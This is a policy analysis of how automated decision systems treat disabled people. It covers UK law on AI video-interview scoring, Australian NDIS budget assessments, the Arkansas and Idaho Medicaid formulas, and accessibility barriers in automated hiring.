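Binns and Kirkham approach the problem through UK equality and data protection law. Their main example is a hypothetical employer that uses an AI service to analyse and score video interviews. They did not test a real product, but they think it plausible that the software would mistake the effects of a speech impairment for ways of speaking associated with weaker candidates in its training data.

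They divide the technical methods for correcting such a system into two families. Disparate learning processes use data on disability during development, but not when the system makes decisions. In the simplest version, developers remove features that correlate with disability, which usually makes the system less accurate. In more complex versions, developers impose a fairness criterion as a constraint during training, or first pass the data through an encoder that removes information about disability. The people whose recordings are used in development have to disclose their impairments, but later applicants do not.

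Under treatment disparity, the system uses disability as an input when it decides about an individual. In the video example, the employer might reweight the software's score for applicants it has identified as having a speech impairment. Drawing on a 2018 paper by Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova, Binns and Kirkham say this gives a better balance between accuracy and equal group results, keeps the ranking within each group, and does not create new disparities inside a group.

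Disparate learning processes can create such disparities. A developer who wants the system to select more disabled people, but cannot tell it who they are, may reward something more common among them, such as a gap in employment. Non-disabled applicants with a gap then benefit, while disabled applicants without one gain nothing. Treatment disparity avoids this. It also keeps the ranking within each group, but that is useful only if the ranking was sound. The two applicants with stammers show how it can be wrong.

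Many developers avoid treatment disparity because they fear it is unlawful discrimination. This fear is largely misplaced for disability in the UK. Binns and Kirkham expect the principle of *Archibald*, that the law sometimes requires more favourable treatment of disabled people, to apply to AI systems too.

They have two main objections to relying on fairness methods. One is that the methods assume neat categories, which suit disability especially badly. A 2022 paper by Buyl and colleagues, which Lenders and Oloo summarise, shows why this matters in recruitment. Someone with a visual impairment may need more time in an online test, someone with a history of illness may have gaps in their CV, and someone with a speech impairment may do badly in an automated video interview. An analyst who puts all three into one category averages over three different barriers at three different stages.

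Buyl and colleagues propose building accommodations into the software based on an applicant's type of disability. For example, it could ignore career gaps for people with a history of illness. Lenders and Oloo's summary also suggests that video software could process sign language to accommodate people with speech impairments. That would help applicants who sign, but many people who stammer do not sign. So even a system designed around types of impairment can make the wrong adjustment for a particular person.

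The other objection is that looking at the outcomes of decisions is not enough. Binns and Kirkham observe that research on AI fairness typically treats discrimination as a property of decisions, whereas equality law covers any practice that puts disabled people at a disadvantage. Some disabled people have particular reason to worry about who will see their data, so a system that handles the data carelessly could indirectly discriminate against them even if its scores were equal. Similarly, if ten people who stammer decided not to apply because the employer offered only video interviews, they would not appear in the applicant table, and every criterion would still hold.

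Binns and Kirkham say an employer could still establish discrimination from outcomes, by comparing the scores of applicants with and without speech impairments. They also accept that both families of methods could have "a meaningful role to play" where there is enough data on disabled people, adequate privacy protection, and other structural measures alongside the technical ones.

The article makes a legal argument. It does not use the term "social model", and it mentions the medical model only in a footnote about the UN convention. That fairness criteria fail disabled people for the reason the social model would suggest is therefore an inference, not the article's claim. The inference seems justified for reasonable adjustments, because that duty starts from a disadvantage caused by a procedure, a building or a missing aid, and none of these appears in S, Y or A. It does not extend to the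 whole argument. For example, the section 6 definition of disability leaves out barriers.

### When one law requires an input that another restricts

Most data about disability is special category data, which gets extra protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law of which the UK kept its own version after Brexit. Binns and Kirkham argue that this protection need not prevent fairness testing. An organisation can compare scores across groups on several legal grounds, including one in UK law specifically for monitoring equality of opportunity.

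The rules are much tighter for treatment disparity, because the system uses a person's disability to decide about that person. Article 22(4) of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic rejection for a job. These decisions may use disability data only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

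Applicants can rarely consent freely, because they may fear losing the job if they refuse. UK law lists 23 conditions that count as substantial public interest, but few fit. The condition on equality of opportunity excludes processing for decisions about a particular individual. Another is open only to not-for-profit bodies that support people with a particular disability, so an ordinary employer cannot use it.

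An employer can therefore risk breaking the law whether or not its software takes disability into account. Software that ignores disability may discriminate indirectly and break equality law, while using information about disability may break data protection law. Binns and Kirkham conclude that in such cases the two laws together could make it impossible to use an AI system lawfully. They think this might sometimes be good, because it would make organisations reconsider systems that a technical correction does not really repair. But they also think it would be a shame if the law prevented disabled people from benefiting from carefully corrected systems.

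This problem arises only when no person is meaningfully involved in the decision and the system cannot be made fair without using disability as an input. An employer that lets every applicant choose between a video and a written interview, for example, does not have to give the scoring software anyone's diagnosis. Article 22(4) is therefore a greater obstacle to correcting a score that a barrier has distorted than to removing the barrier.

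### The UK rules since February 2026

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 in the UK with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Previously, every solely automated decision with significant effects needed consent, a contract or authorisation by law. That restriction now applies only to decisions based entirely or partly on special category data, and Article 22B sets out the conditions for them.

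The ICO applies the rules to hiring in *Lawful basis*, part of a 2026 report on recruitment, and explains the new conditions in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026). Together, the two documents suggest that an employer still has few options.

| Condition in Article 22B | Difficulty for an employer that scores interviews |
|---|---|
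| Explicit consent | Unlikely to be valid at most stages of recruitment, because applicants may fear that refusing will end their application |
| Necessary for a contract, with a substantial public interest condition | Unlikely to cover shortlisting, testing or interviews, because the employer does not yet know whom it will hire |
| Required or authorised by law, with a substantial public interest condition | The ICO reads "authorised" broadly, but the employer still needs one of the 23 conditions, and the one on equality of opportunity excludes decisions about individuals |

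The ICO does not require a statute that mentions automated decisions. An organisation may be able to rely on a general legal power if automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to achieve its purpose. An employer might argue that its duty to make reasonable adjustments provides this authority. The ICO says that including disability status as an input could be one way to meet that duty, and that leaving it out could make indirect discrimination more likely. But the employer would still need a substantial public interest condition, so the problem Binns and Kirkham described seems to persist in hiring.

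Consent may be valid in narrow circumstances. The ICO suggests that an employer could offer a clear alternative without automated decisions and ensure that applicants who choose it are not disadvantaged. An employer that did this would have less need to adjust the software's scores, because applicants could opt out of the automated interview.

The reform may have made it relatively more attractive to ignore disability. If a decision involves no special category data, an employer can now automate it on the basis of "legitimate interests", which means weighing its own interests against applicants' rights. The ICO thinks this will usually be the most suitable basis in recruitment. If the employer adds disability as an input to make the scores fairer, the stricter conditions apply again. So an organisation could find it easier to comply with the law when its system accidentally penalises stammering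 than when its system tries to correct for it.

An organisation whose system passes fairness tests could still be breaking equality law, and even its position under data protection law is uncertain. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the status of inferred health data depends on whether the organisation intends to infer it or to treat people differently because of it. Under the ICO's older guidance on fairness, an organisation needs a special category condition if its system infers such data, "whether unintentional or not". A model that has learned to recognise a stammer without anyone intending it might fall under the older wording but not the newer one.

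Applicants have some protection in either case. After a solely automated decision with significant effects, the employer must give them information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards could help an applicant who suspects that a stammer affected the score, but only after the rejection. The guidance may also change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still listed the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. These changes affect only the UK.

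### Contextual equality

Even without the data protection problem, a developer would have to decide which groups to compare. European courts let judges choose both the disadvantaged group and the comparison group case by case, an approach Wachter and colleagues call "contextual equality". In the example of the thousand applicants, a judge would find no disparity between disabled and non-disabled people, but would find selection rates of 0% for people with speech impairments and 20% for everyone else. A developer who fixes the groups in advance makes this choice before anyone has complained.

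Wachter and colleagues propose that courts start with a common statistic, conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, among applicants who are similar in some relevant way. The employer in the example accepted 200 qualified applicants and rejected 200. Disabled people make up 10% of both groups, so there is no disparity for disabled people as a whole. But people with speech impairments make up 2% of those rejected and none of those accepted. Someone using the statistic would find this problem only if they thought to check speech impairments separately.

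It is meant to do less than a pass-or-fail fairness test, because judges would still interpret the result. This would suit cases about reasonable adjustments fairly well, since a judge could take the 2% as a reason to ask about the interview without having to treat it as proof of discrimination, or the absence of such a figure as proof of compliance.

### Justice instead of fairness

In *What is the Point of Fairness?*, Bennett and Keyes (2019) argue that research on AI and disability should focus on justice rather than fairness. They draw on the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who argues that people who pursue fairness try to raise the position of disadvantaged people without addressing the privileges of others. In her view, they also rely on well-defined traits, usually consider one kind of disadvantage at a time, and focus on particular goods such as jobs while overlooking the standards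 and institutions behind them.

Bennett and Keyes illustrate the difference with two kinds of software. The first is computer vision that diagnoses autism from children's facial expressions and movements. Existing diagnoses are biased by gender, race and class, so a model that learns from them may fail to recognise autistic girls or autistic children who are not white. Someone concerned with fairness might collect more diverse data. Bennett and Keyes ask two questions that would remain even if the software were equally accurate for every group: whether it would strengthen psychiatrists' power to decide who counts as autistic, and whether an earlier diagnosis is always good for a child, given the stigma and harmful therapies that can follow.

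The second is software that describes the surroundings to blind people. It often fails to recognise household objects that are common in poorer or non-Western homes, and more varied training data could improve this. Bennett and Keyes worry that better recognition could also be used for surveillance, and that people would trust the software over a blind person's own judgement. Blind people who use such tools might weigh these risks differently, but Bennett and Keyes, writing a short position paper, did not ask them.

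The argument is strongest when the purpose of a system is itself in dispute. For the video interviews, it raises the question of why an employer should score how people speak at all, which none of the fairness criteria addresses. It is less useful to an employer that must soon decide whether to give someone a written interview, because Bennett and Keyes do not say how to tell when an outcome is just. They also concede that applying a principle of fairness is "an improvement over inaction". Their examples show that equal accuracy is not sufficient, but someone still has to measure a diagnostic tool's errors to find out that it fails to recognise autistic girls and is worse for them than its overall accuracy suggests.

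### What subgroup comparisons can still reveal

The main reason to keep fairness metrics is that comparing selection rates can reveal a pattern that no individual could see. An applicant who stammers and receives an automatic rejection does not know that nine others with speech impairments received one too. Wachter and colleagues point out that people who discriminate often give their victims some sign of it through their attitudes and behaviour. Software gives fewer such signs. The ICO likewise considers statistical approaches useful for identifying discriminatory effects, although they are unlikely to explain how or why the unfairness arises.

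Researchers have rarely looked for such patterns among disabled people. Only eight of the 1,570 papers in Lenders and Oloo's review focused on disabled people. The review relied on titles and abstracts, so it may have missed some, but the number would still be small.

More data would make the comparison in the hiring example much more informative. If three hiring rounds each had ten applicants with speech impairments and the employer rejected all 30, the probability of this happening by chance at a 20% selection rate would be 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. That would be strong evidence of a problem, but the employer could count these applicants only if they had disclosed their impairments and the employer had lawfully kept that information.

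The employer would still not know whether a written interview would fix the problem, but a small group of paid testers could again help. Suppose ten people with speech impairments answer similar questions by video and in writing, in random order, and all ten score higher in writing. If the format made no difference, the chance of this would be 0.5^10, also about 0.1%. Since everybody might do better in writing, the employer would need to run the same test with people without speech impairments and compare the gains.

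An individual applicant can sometimes find out more than group figures would show. Binns and Kirkham write that an applicant can use data protection law to get a copy of the interview and its score, and that the employer might also have to explain which parts of the video lowered the score. If those were the moments when the applicant stammered, the explanation would help support a discrimination claim, even if nobody else with a speech impairment had applied.

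The employer also needs to ask the applicant which alternative would work. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the regulator found employers offering adjustments such as a telephone interview to disabled applicants who could not use an automated method. A telephone interview may suit someone who cannot see the screen, but it would be another barrier for many people who stammer.

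## What happened when governments calculated disability support by formula?

An employer can often leave disability out of its scoring, but an agency that pays for disability support has to measure something about each person to set an amount. The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) runs Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for personal care, therapy, equipment and other support for people with significant and permanent disabilities.

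Australian governments have twice tried to replace much of the judgement of NDIS planners with a standard assessment and a fixed calculation. They abandoned the first attempt in 2021, before it came into general use, and plan to start the second in April 2027. Arkansas and Idaho did use formulas, and courts intervened in both states. Evidence of what happened to people's support therefore comes from the American cases, and the Australian case is mainly useful for understanding how such a system is designed and what people fear from it.

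### The assessments abandoned in 2021

People who apply to the NDIS send in reports from their own doctors and therapists, and planners decide which supports to fund. The government argued that this produced inconsistent decisions and that professionals exaggerated their clients' disabilities out of sympathy. van Toorn and Scully (2023), in *Unveiling algorithmic power*, describe the "independent assessments" it proposed instead. Together with the budget proposals that the NDIA (2021) announced that June, the process would have worked like this:

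1. A health professional employed by a private contractor, and not already treating the applicant, would go through several standard questionnaires with them.
2. The answers would produce scores for "functional capacity", meaning how well the person manages everyday activities.
3. A computer program would combine the scores with other data, such as age and type of disability, and place the person in one of about 400 profiles, often called personas.
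4. The profile would supply a draft budget, which the person could see before meeting a planner. An NDIA official, known as a delegate, would make the final decision.

One of the questionnaires was the World Health Organization's Disability Assessment Schedule (WHODAS), which covers cognition, mobility, self-care, getting along with people, life activities and participation. The assessor adds up the scores to get a level of severity from "none" to "extreme". Someone with great difficulty walking and washing can get the same total as someone with moderate difficulty in everything, even though they need different kinds of help.

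Accounts of the profiles differed. *NDIS changes* (Stone, 2021), written for a disability organisation, said they would use gender, age and postcode, while NDIA officials mentioned disability type, age and "a range of other factors". National Disability Services, which represents providers, described the profiles as an expanded version of the agency's existing Typical Support Packages and said the government's papers left questions about how the agency would set funding for each one. The scheme had almost 500,000 participants, so an average profile would have covered about 1,250 people.

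### Questions about barriers

The NDIA had questionnaires about people's surroundings as well as their abilities. Its *Final Evaluation Report Independent Assessment Pilot 2* (2021) names a measure of children's participation and environment among the tools that assessors found harder to use. It also lists the Craig Hospital Inventory of Environmental Factors (CHIEF). In the short version of the CHIEF, people say how often in the past year various things were a barrier to activities that matter to them.

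It is much less clear whether the answers would have affected anyone's budget. The evaluators left budgets out of their study, and the descriptions of the profiles mention functional capacity but not barriers. Barriers may have been among the "other factors", but there is no good evidence that they were. If they weren't, an assessor could have recorded the stairs at someone's front door without changing that person's profile or draft budget.

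The pilot went better than one might expect from the public argument. Contractors had completed 3,759 assessments by the end of May 2021, averaging 3 hours 22 minutes each. Of about 900 participants and supporters who rated the experience in a survey, 70% called it good or better. About two thirds thought the report was a very good or excellent reflection of the person's functional capacity, but respondents wanted it to include more about their circumstances, goals and support needs. Both the assessments and the survey were voluntary, so people who distrusted the process may have stayed away. Respondents were also rating an interview that had not yet been used to decide their funding.

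### Opposition and van Toorn and Scully's study

Some critics accepted independent assessment in principle. VALID (2021), a disability organisation in Victoria, told a parliamentary inquiry that it did not oppose the concept, which official reviews had recommended in 2011 and 2019. An occupational therapist writing in Every Australian Counts' *Are the proposed Independent Assessment tools capable of informing funding decisions* objected to the particular tools, calling it "entirely inappropriate" to use them to decide eligibility, which they were not designed to do. On 9 July 2021 the government announced that the assessments would not go ahead, according to the Parliament of Australia.

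van Toorn and Scully studied the dispute through the inquiry's records, which include 376 submissions and eight public hearings, and through eight interviews held between January and July 2022. Five of the interviewees worked for disability organisations, two were current or former NDIA staff, and one had done both kinds of work. The researchers coded the material for recurring themes and found three main concerns:

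- The system would reduce people's lives to a few categories.
- It would give measurements of the body more weight than disabled people's own knowledge.
- Mistakes in the categories would lead to an unfair distribution of money.

One NDIA official approvingly described the plan as "functional capacity in", after which the algorithm runs and produces a budget. Bruce Bonyhady, an architect of the NDIS and its first chair, called this "roboplanning", comparing it to "robodebt", an automated Australian system that had wrongly issued debt notices to welfare recipients by averaging their incomes. Bonyhady argued that the result could not be objective because choosing the tools, questions and weights required judgements.

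Other witnesses gave examples of context that the assessments missed. An assessor might ask whether someone washes fruit or takes their shoes off indoors, but in remote Western Australia some people pick food from the bush and many children don't wear shoes. An advocate explained that hearing and vision impairments interact differently from one deafblind person to another. Another witness acknowledged that the questionnaires asked about relationships and community life, but felt they missed most of what mattered.

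The study explains the objections well, but it cannot show how often the formula would have set a wrong budget. The interviewees were people with special knowledge of the proposal, and every civil society organisation at the hearings opposed it. Almost all Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander respondents to the pilot survey described their assessments as culturally appropriate, which is evidence against the cultural objection. But the pilot had too few participants from the Northern Territory, which has many remote communities, to settle the objection about fruit and shoes.

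### The I-CAN interview

Parliament changed the law in 2024 to allow another method, called new framework planning. Its main tool is a modified version of the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs, version 6 (I-CAN). The NDIA's *Assessments and Budgeting co-design working group meeting December 2025* (2025) traces the tool to the late 1990s and to the principles of the ICF, the World Health Organization's classification. In a semi-structured interview, an accredited assessor covers set topics but can adapt the conversation to the person.

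The interview covers 12 areas of life, or domains, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026) divides into 54 subdomains:

- mobility
- domestic life
- self-care
- community, social and civic life
- communication
- learning and applying knowledge
- general tasks and demands
- lifelong learning
- interpersonal relationships
- behaviour of concern
- mental and emotional health
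- physical health

For each relevant area, the assessor records how often the person needs support and how much, rather than what they can do. Suppose a man can use his own toilet alone because his bathroom has rails. If he moved to a house without them, he would need help and his score would change, even if his body stayed the same. The score therefore reflects his surroundings to some extent without a separate question about barriers. But the score alone doesn't show whether he needs a helper or a set of rails.

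Other parts of the assessment could. A questionnaire on personal and environmental circumstances covers living arrangements, help from family and friends, work, education and equipment. Another 23 targeted assessments cover particular needs, including home modifications, wheelchairs and epilepsy. Some relevant questions already exist. For example, a list of questions from the NDIA (2024) includes "not fully accessible" as a possible answer about a young child's living arrangements.

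*New framework planning*, a fact sheet on the assessment from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, gives the example of Thanh, a 26-year-old woman whose wheelchair is more than eight years old and no longer fits. She brings information from her occupational therapist, and the assessor confirms that she needs a new wheelchair. The case is easy because the therapist has already identified the problem and the equipment that would solve it. If Thanh could not get to work because her local station had no lift, the questionnaire might record that she was out of work, but an individual NDIS budget could not pay for a lift there.

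Impairments still limit what the scheme will fund. Each participant receives a notice listing the categories of impairment that qualify them for support. According to a draft of the NDIA's *Opening remarks to Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee*, the assessment is "holistic", but funding can only relate to impairments that meet the scheme's requirements. An assessor could therefore record a real need that the budget leaves out because it comes from an impairment that doesn't meet them. According to the Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission on new framework planning NDIS Rules* (2026), the agency currently also records diagnoses and uses them to determine funding, while its notices list only the broad categories.

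### From the interview to a budget

After the I-CAN interview, NDIA staff will calculate a person's funding by applying a separate set of rules, the budget method, to the assessment report. The rules divide support into 18 categories. Eight make up a flexible budget, which people can largely spend as they choose on approved supports, and the other ten are for stated purposes. A second fact sheet, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New framework planning*, sets out five ways of calculating the amounts.

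| How the agency sets the amount | Examples |
|---|---|
| Estimate the hours needed and multiply by an hourly price | Help at home |
| Place the person at a level of need relative to others, with funding for each level | Therapy, support coordination |
| Use a quote or a benchmark price | Home modifications, assistance animals |
| Use amounts set by policy | Behaviour support, private transport |
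| Pay a single amount to everyone eligible | Specialised driver training |

The method adjusts most categories for people in remote places. For help at home, it also makes a deduction for unpaid support, depending on how frequent and durable that support is. The calculation might look like this:

annual funding = (H − k × U) × price × 52

H is the number of hours of help a person needs each week, U is the number of hours that family or friends provide, and k is the share of those unpaid hours that the agency deducts. Suppose a woman needs 28 hours a week, her sister provides 14 of them, and support costs 70 Australian dollars an hour. She receives $50,960 a year if k is 1, $76,440 if k is 0.5, and $101,920 if k is 0. In this invented example, the agency's choice of k can change her funding more than a moderate error in the interview would.

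A system can record someone's circumstances in detail and use them to reduce support. The relational model would draw attention to the sister, who may be exhausted, and the woman, who may not want to depend on her. In an earlier consultation, respondents asked the government to treat unpaid support as voluntary and finite. Some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander respondents feared officials would interpret cultural obligations as unlimited capacity to care, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Rules* (2026).

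For support in the community, the proposed method would give eligible participants a default amount instead of one that a delegate chooses, deliberately ignoring some differences between people. A blind woman with a reliable bus service and one with no footpath to her bus stop could get the same amount, even though the second needs more help to go out. The agency would avoid inconsistent decisions between delegates but lose a chance to respond to the missing footpath.

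### The position in December 2026

Parliament passed a further law on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day. The NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026) summarises the law's effects on access, plans, prices and providers. The law supports the new planning system, which was first authorised in 2024. Adults will begin moving to that system in April 2027, delayed from mid-2026, and the government expects everyone to have moved by December 2030.

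The budget method was still under development when the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing published *New Framework Planning and NDIS Supports Consultation* in August 2026, for a consultation that closed on 14 October. The paper explains which parts of the assessment feed into each category and outlines how the agency will set the amounts. It does not give the full calculations, such as how a particular set of answers becomes a number of hours. The department promised to provide those details later in 2026, after more testing, and to release drafts of all eight new rules before the end of the year.

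Staff will carry out the interviews and review the reports, and in an update on *a new way of planning*, the NDIA promises that plans will "always be approved by real people". But the law requires staff to apply the budget method to the assessment report, so a delegate who thinks the result is too low may have little power to raise it. In this respect the new system could be stricter than the 2021 proposal, which treated the draft budget as a starting point for discussion.

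It is also unclear how far the agency may automate other decisions. The Medical Marketing Group's guide for providers lists automated administrative decision-making among the subjects of the 2026 Bill. But a marketing company's summary is weak evidence of what the final Act permits, and it does not show that software may approve a plan.

Participants can ask for an internal review of a plan and then appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, an independent body. If someone has concerns about the assessment report, a delegate can arrange a replacement assessment. But if the rules fix the calculation, the tribunal will presumably have to follow them too. An appeal could then correct a report that missed a person's night-time care, but might not help someone whose report is accurate and whose budget the rules set too low.

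The new law also limits early reassessments. A participant can request one if their support needs or living arrangements have changed in a significant and ongoing way, and the agency has 90 days to decide whether to do it. Plans under the new system may last up to five years. Someone with intermittent fatigue who was interviewed on a good day may find it hard to show a change, because the fatigue was there all along. They can still ask for a plan variation to cover short-term or urgent needs.

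### Consistency or discretion

The agency mainly argues that people with similar needs should get similar support, whichever official they meet. Discretion can favour people with confident families, good professional reports and the time to argue. The NDIA's *Factors affecting plan budget and utilisation*, an internal request for research, states that greater disadvantage is associated with lower plan budgets. Poorer people are unlikely to need less disability support, so this is a reason to take the agency's argument seriously. However, the document only requests research and does not establish how much of the gap comes from planners' decisions.

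A formula can be consistent but inaccurate. Suppose four people in the same profile need $40,000, $50,000, $70,000 and $80,000 a year, and the formula gives each of them $60,000. Its average error is $15,000. Planners who look at each person's circumstances would do better only if their average error were smaller than that. The choice therefore depends on whether needs vary more within a profile than planners' judgements vary around the right answer.

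Planners may underfund people who cannot make a good case, whereas a formula underfunds people who need more than its inputs suggest, such as those who face barriers it does not record. A formula built from past budgets can also carry old inequalities into the new amounts. NDIA staff knew of this danger, since the internal request described a project to correct for such biases.

The 2021 proposal aimed for consistent funding between people with similar characteristics, while the new system aims for it between people with similar support needs. This is a better target because needs can reflect a person's surroundings. How much better will depend on the interview and the calculations that follow it.

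The agency also expects people to need fewer expensive reports. This would help, because paying for specialists is a barrier to getting support. The saving will be smaller for people with complex needs, since most targeted assessments still rely on reports from health professionals.

Critics doubt that I-CAN is ready. In *Developing a new support needs assessment*, the NDIA calls the tool the "gold standard" and cites more than 20 years of development, several research studies and its use in a programme for older Australians. Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, reports claims from a Senate submission and an anonymous tip that I-CAN lacks proper validation and independent review. Amaze (2026), an autism organisation, told the government that nobody had yet tested the proposed assessment for validity, accessibility or cultural safety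 with Autistic people. The agency and its critics are partly addressing different questions, because a tool may describe support needs well without having been shown to set fair budgets for a whole national scheme.

The two sides also use the word "algorithm" differently. The NDIA told its working group that I-CAN is "not a computer algorithm", which is fair because I-CAN is an interview. But the rules that convert the interview report into money are an algorithm in the ordinary sense, even if staff apply them by hand. When the tool was announced, Georgia van Toorn told Information Age, a technology magazine, that an example of I-CAN's output did not show how the scores would determine budgets. The August papers only outline how this would work.

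Staff approval may not correct many mistakes either. *United against algorithms* (van Toorn, 2024) reports signs that NDIA case workers already defer to packages generated from diagnosis and demographic data, although they have the power to change them. Van Toorn attributes this deference to a lack of training and resources. The government denied that a "massive algorithm program" lay behind the scheme.

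### What a 70% success rate on appeal shows

Information Age reported that the tribunal had overturned 70% of appealed NDIS decisions in one period of 2024, and took this as a sign that the systems behind those decisions were largely inaccurate. The figure concerns the existing planning process, not I-CAN, and appealed decisions are not a random sample of all decisions.

Suppose the agency makes 100,000 decisions, people appeal against 2,000 of them, and 1,400 appeals succeed. Then 70% of appeals succeed, but only 1.4% of all decisions change. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate among the other 98,000 decisions may be far lower than 70%. But we can't assume that rate is zero, because many people with a wrong decision lack the energy, evidence or legal help to appeal. An appeal may also succeed because of medical evidence that the original official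 never saw.

A high success rate among appeals still shows that the agency often defends decisions that are overturned when reviewed, and that people who can't appeal may be losing support they should have. To estimate the overall error rate, the agency could have independent assessors reassess a random sample of cases, including those in which nobody complained.

### Arkansas

In Arkansas, Medicaid pays for carers to help disabled and older people at home. Nurses used to assess people and set their weekly hours by judgement. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to sort people into groups with set numbers of hours. It used about 60 facts from a longer assessment, such as symptoms, diagnoses and the help a person needed.

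Colin Lecher described the results in *The Verge* in 2018. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours of help a week. After the change she got 32, although her condition had not improved. In another case, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because the person had no foot. The answer was literally correct, but the algorithm could not take into account why the assessor gave it.

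The software also had coding errors that left diabetes and cerebral palsy out of the calculation, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people, according to van Toorn. Fixing the code would have helped them but would not have changed the basic design, which gave everyone in a group the same hours however much their homes and families differed.

The courts stopped the formula on procedural grounds. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against it because the people suing were likely to show that the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. A county judge struck down the rule in 2018 for the same reason. The rulings restored some protection to people who had lost hours but did not decide whether such a formula could measure need fairly.

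### Idaho

Idaho used a formula to set annual Medicaid budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor recorded each person's skills, behaviour and needs, and a spreadsheet used the answers to predict what the person's support should cost, with weights the state had derived from past spending. Many budgets fell sharply from 2011. When people asked why, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

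The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, which represented the people affected, obtained the formula through a lawsuit. Its experts found that officials had discarded about two thirds of the historical records because of missing or implausible entries and built the formula from the rest. The remaining records may not have been typical of the people whose budgets depended on the formula.

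In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. The state later agreed in a settlement to develop a new method. This ruling went further than the one in Arkansas because it examined how the formula worked, but it did not forbid budget formulas or require the state to record barriers.

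### Separating the causes

A person whose support falls may be the victim of several different faults, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | How to detect it | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Two people get the same amount for community support, though one has no usable footpath | Compare the formula's result with a detailed assessment at home | Record the missing facts, or let staff depart from the formula |
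| Bad code or data | Arkansas left cerebral palsy out of its calculation | Run test cases and check each step | Correct the error and recalculate past decisions |
| Secrecy | Idaho called its formula a trade secret | Ask whether a person can reproduce their own result | Publish the inputs, weights and reasons |
| Budget limits | Officials lower the amount for everyone at a given level of need | Compare funding before and after, with needs held constant | More money, or an open decision about what to cut |

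Only the first cause directly concerns the social model. A medical formula can have correct code and a fully public method but still leave out barriers such as an inaccessible footpath, and a formula that records every barrier can fail if somebody enters the wrong weight.

Budget limits are the easiest cause to mistake for a technical fault. If an agency estimates that its participants need $120 million of support and the government provides $100 million, a sixth of the need goes unmet. Better data on barriers would change who goes without support but would not reduce the total shortfall. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Reforms Consultation Hub* (2026) describes costs as rising rapidly and lists slower growth as one of the aims of reform. The NDIA's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026) announced reductions to some budgets over the following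 12 months, well before the first person was due to have a budget under the new method, so those reductions cannot be blamed on I-CAN.

Secrecy makes all the other causes harder to find. Without an explanation, someone whose weekly help falls from 56 hours to 32 cannot tell whether the reason is a missing diagnosis code, an unrecorded flight of stairs or a lower spending limit. Respondents to the Australian consultation asked for a report that shows the evidence, how the agency weighed their circumstances and how the assessment led to the budget. A participant could then at least tell whether to correct the report, challenge the calculation or object to the policy.

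## What does the evidence from automated hiring show?

A hiring system can disadvantage disabled applicants through prejudice, by marking them down because their application mentions a disability, or through barriers, such as a test that does not work with a screen reader. Researchers can test for prejudice by submitting two applications that differ only in whether they mention a disability. This method cannot detect barriers, because an inaccessible test impedes a blind applicant whether or not anyone knows they are blind. Experiments on language models have mostly tested for prejudice, while evidence about barriers comes mainly from surveys, interviews and legal complaints.

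### One application, stage by stage

Suppose Maya, who is blind, applies for a customer service job at a large American company. She uses a screen reader and would use the same one in the job. The company uses recruitment software from several vendors.

| Stage | What could go wrong | What Maya would have to ask for | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software ranks her CV | It marks her down for a scholarship from a blind students' association | Nothing, because she never learns how it ranked her | The company tests the software, then corrects it or stops using it |
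| A chatbot books her interview | It offers times but cannot handle any other request | A member of staff to talk to | The vendor adds a way to reach one |
| An identity check films her face | She cannot see the frame that her face has to fill | Another way to prove who she is | The company accepts a different proof |
| A timed game uses picture puzzles | The pictures have no descriptions, and security rules forbid other programs | An accessible version or a different test | The vendor allows screen readers and describes the pictures, or the company replaces the game |
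| She records answers to video questions | The countdown appears only on the screen | A spoken countdown or a live interview | The vendor repairs the page, or a recruiter interviews her |
| A recruiter reads the ranked list | Her low score looks like anyone else's | A fresh assessment | The recruiter sets the score aside |

Maya would normally send these requests to the company, which may not control the software. A recruiter then has to contact the vendor, who can help only if the  
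option has been built. ERE's *The Hidden Cost of AI in Hiring* (2026), a talk for recruiters, describes an AI scheduler that could not process a request to move an interview from phone to video so that the candidate could have captions. Maya also can't ask about the puzzles until she knows about them, and by then the timer may already be running.

Extra time may not be enough. Suppose the vendor scores the game by correct answers per minute. A sighted applicant solves 24 puzzles in six minutes and scores 4. Maya also solves 24 but takes 12 minutes because she has to listen to each description, so she scores 2. Doubling her time limit lets her finish but leaves her score at 2. The vendor has to change the scoring as well, or the company has to assess the skill another way.

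Maya's request also reveals her disability. If the company adds the request to the record that the ranking software reads, she could get past the barrier but face prejudice instead. The company can keep such requests out of the software's input, but the recruiter who arranges a live interview will probably still learn of her disability.

### What disabled applicants report

Applicants have described several of these problems. In *Working with the Machine*, written for the American Foundation for the Blind, Shock and Silverman (2026) analysed survey answers from 362 people who had looked for work in the previous two years, 251 of them disabled. About 42% had been required to take an automated test or interview, and disabled people were as likely as others to have taken one.

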